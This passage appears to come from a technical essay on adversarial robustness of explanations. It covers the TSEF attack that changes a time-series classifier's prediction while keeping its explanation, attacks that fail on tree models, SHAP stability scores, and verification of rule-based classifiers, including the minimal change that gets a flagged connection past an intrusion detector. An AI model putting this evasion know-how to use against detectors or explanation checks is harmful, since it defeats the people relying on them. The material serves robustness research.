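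The test is probably not necessary for logical rules. Under the hypothetical lender's FICO rule, one extra point changes the decision for an applicant at 649, but the credit score is the only feature that matters in both cases. An explainer that ranked features by importance would correctly give the same ranking both times, so its sensitivity would be zero.

A better version for rules would check whether the two antecedents conflict. For example, "FICO ≤ 649" and "FICO ≥ 650" mention the same feature but can't both be true. Two rules that hold for every input and predict different classes must conflict, as explanations and counterexamples do, so if an explainer returns two such rules that don't conflict, at least one of them has exceptions. A conflict doesn't show that either rule is correct, since both can have exceptions.

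### Changing the class and keeping the explanation

The survey by Baniecki and Biecek lists the ten most common attacks on explanations. Only one changes the prediction while keeping the explanation, and it requires planting a backdoor in the model. In February 2026, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* achieved the same result by altering only the input.

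A program called TSEF attacks explanations that map which moments in a signal, such as a heart recording, mattered most. The attacker knows both the classifier and the explainer, and chooses a false class and a target map, which usually highlights the part of the signal that supports the true class. TSEF then looks for a change that produces both without altering any point by more than 10% of the signal's range. It first finds a few connected stretches of the signal where changes most affect the class and the map, then adjusts the strength of different frequencies within them. Ordinary attacks change every point a little, which tends to spread the explanation over the whole signal.

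The table compares TSEF with projected gradient descent, which attacks only the class, and with random changes. Each entry gives the share of signals that ended up in the chosen false class, then how well the maps from the explainer, TimeX++, matched the target, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Attack | Artificial signals | Heart recordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random changes | 1.4%, 0.786 | 9.3%, 0.636 |
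| Projected gradient descent | 84.6%, 0.258 | 94.6%, 0.639 |
| TSEF | 84.8%, 0.845 | 95.1%, 0.713 |

On the artificial signals, someone watching for changes in the explanation would probably notice the ordinary attack but not TSEF, whose maps matched the target better than maps from random changes did. On the heart recordings, even the ordinary attack disturbed the maps no more than random changes did, so a stable explanation was no evidence that the predicted class was trustworthy, with or without TSEF. The attack was less effective on recordings used to detect epilepsy, where it reached the false class only 19.9% of the time with the same explainer.

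These results give the two goals separately, as a success rate and an average match. The four counts in the stop-sign table suggest a more direct measure, the share of signals on which the attack achieved both goals.

The explanations are maps rather than logical rules. A map shows where the model found its evidence but not which class the evidence supports, so it can't contradict the predicted class. A rule such as red ∧ octagonal → stop sign can, because it names a class. If an attacker keeps both concepts and changes the predicted class to "speed limit", the frozen rule is false for that picture, and comparing the rule with the prediction catches the attack. But if the explainer runs again and reports red ∧ octagonal → speed limit, someone who looks only at the conditions can miss the attack, because they are the same as before.

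TSEF also needs the gradient of the explanation with respect to the input, so it doesn't apply directly to sampling-based methods such as Anchors. An attacker would have to use repeated queries or attack a substitute. For rules over concept detectors, these gradients are available, and the attack on agreement described above likewise tries to change the class without changing the antecedent.

### When the attack is too weak

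A rule or model can also pass a test because the attack was unsuitable. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, July 2026) tested classifiers that detect phishing websites and malicious network traffic. It summarises robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over all attack budgets from zero to a maximum, here 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The table shows the results for phishing websites. XGBoost is a widely used program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

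| | Random forest | XGBoost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without an attack | 0.977 | 0.981 |
| Robustness under ZOO | 0.915 | 0.980 |
| Robustness under HopSkipJump | 0.805 | 0.653 |
| Robustness under Square Attack | 0.793 | 0.362 |

Square Attack shows that XGBoost is less robust than the random forest, whereas ZOO alone suggests that XGBoost is more robust and almost impossible to attack. ZOO estimates a slope by changing one feature very slightly and measuring how the output changes. A decision tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, so the estimated slope is nearly always zero and the attack moves at random. Running ZOO for ten times as many steps did not help. Square Attack tries larger random changes and keeps those that increase the error. Over five repetitions with different random choices, the gap between the two attacks averaged between 0.53 and 0.58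 on each of the four datasets.

This lesson also applies to logical rules, although the study includes none. A rule's output is only true or false, so it also has no slope for an attack to follow, and an attack that relies on one can fail and make the rule look safe. The tester should attack the underlying scores where they are available, and otherwise use a search that makes larger jumps.

Steps that are too small can also make robustness look higher than it is. For a neural network on one of the traffic datasets, projected gradient descent with steps of 0.01 left a robustness of 0.761, whereas a single large step reduced it to 0.713. With steps of 0.10, projected gradient descent reduced it to 0.674. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute the weaker result to how the attack keeps each step within the budget. A simpler explanation is that ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.10, a third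 of the largest budget.

The study also measures the stability of explanations. Let D(ε) be the average change in SHAP's feature scores at budget ε. The Explainability Stability Index, or ESI, is

1 − (average of D(ε) / D(ε_max) over all budgets up to ε_max).

On the phishing data under the ZOO attack, ESI was 0.287 for the random forest and 0.111 for XGBoost. The attack barely changed XGBoost's predictions but still changed its explanations, much as erasing a concept can leave the predicted class unchanged. Rajhans and Khawarev rightly conclude that robust predictions and stable explanations need separate tests. The changed explanations weren't necessarily wrong, though. Their version of SHAP computes exact scores for tree models, so a different explanation may correctly describe a different calculation with the same outcome.

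ESI also hides the size of the change, because it divides by D(ε_max). If the explanations changed twice as much at every budget, ESI would stay the same, and any change that grows in proportion to the budget gives an ESI of 0.5. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge this artefact. On a dataset of encrypted traffic under Square Attack, ESI was 0.176 for XGBoost and 0.093 for the random forest, even though XGBoost's SHAP scores had moved about ten times as far. That tenfold difference is uncertain too, since the two models' SHAP scores are in different units. Counting the inputs on which a rule stopped firing or stopped matching the class avoids both problems.

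### Searching for failures and proving their absence

Dankworth and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as the part of verification that tries to show a claim is false. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a rule holds for every change to an image within a budget. A search that finds no counterexample leaves the claim open. A proof can settle it, but only for the budget, distance measure and model it covers.

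A verifier can check the rule red ∧ octagonal ↔ stop sign around a given picture by looking for each way to break it:

- The detectors report red and octagonal, but some other class has the highest score. This takes one query for each rival class.
- "Stop sign" has the highest score, but the detectors don't report red.
- "Stop sign" has the highest score, but the detectors don't report octagonal.

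If the verifier shows that none of these can happen within the budget, the rule is faithful to the model on every permitted version of the picture. Linear concept detectors add little work, since each is one more weighted sum over a layer the verifier already has to analyse, but the rest of the network is as hard to verify as before.

Search and proof work best together, because search sets an upper limit on worst-case fidelity and proof sets a lower one. The attacks above broke the rule on 220 of the 500 pictures. Suppose a verifier proves the rule safe on 230 of the other 280 and runs out of time on the remaining 50. Worst-case fidelity is then between 230 / 500 = 46% and 280 / 500 = 56%. Better attacks or more computing time for the verifier can only narrow this range. Where model counting is feasible, it also estimates how common the failures are among the permitted inputs.

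If the rules are the classifier, the smallest change to an input that alters the decision may be easy to compute exactly. *IDSForge* (2026) describes a network intrusion detector that learns rules with a neural network and then classifies connections with the rules alone. Each rule gives permitted ranges for some features of a connection. The detector accepts a connection that satisfies at least one rule and flags any other as malicious. The smallest change that gets a flagged connection accepted is therefore its distance to the nearest rule. Suppose the nearest rule requires one feature to be at most 0.60 and another to be between 0.20 and 0.50. A flagged connection with the values 0.70 and 0.40 is 0.10 from that rule under the L∞ measure, so no smaller change can get it accepted. The calculation treats the features as freely adjustable, so it doesn't show whether an intruder could produce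 real traffic with the new values.
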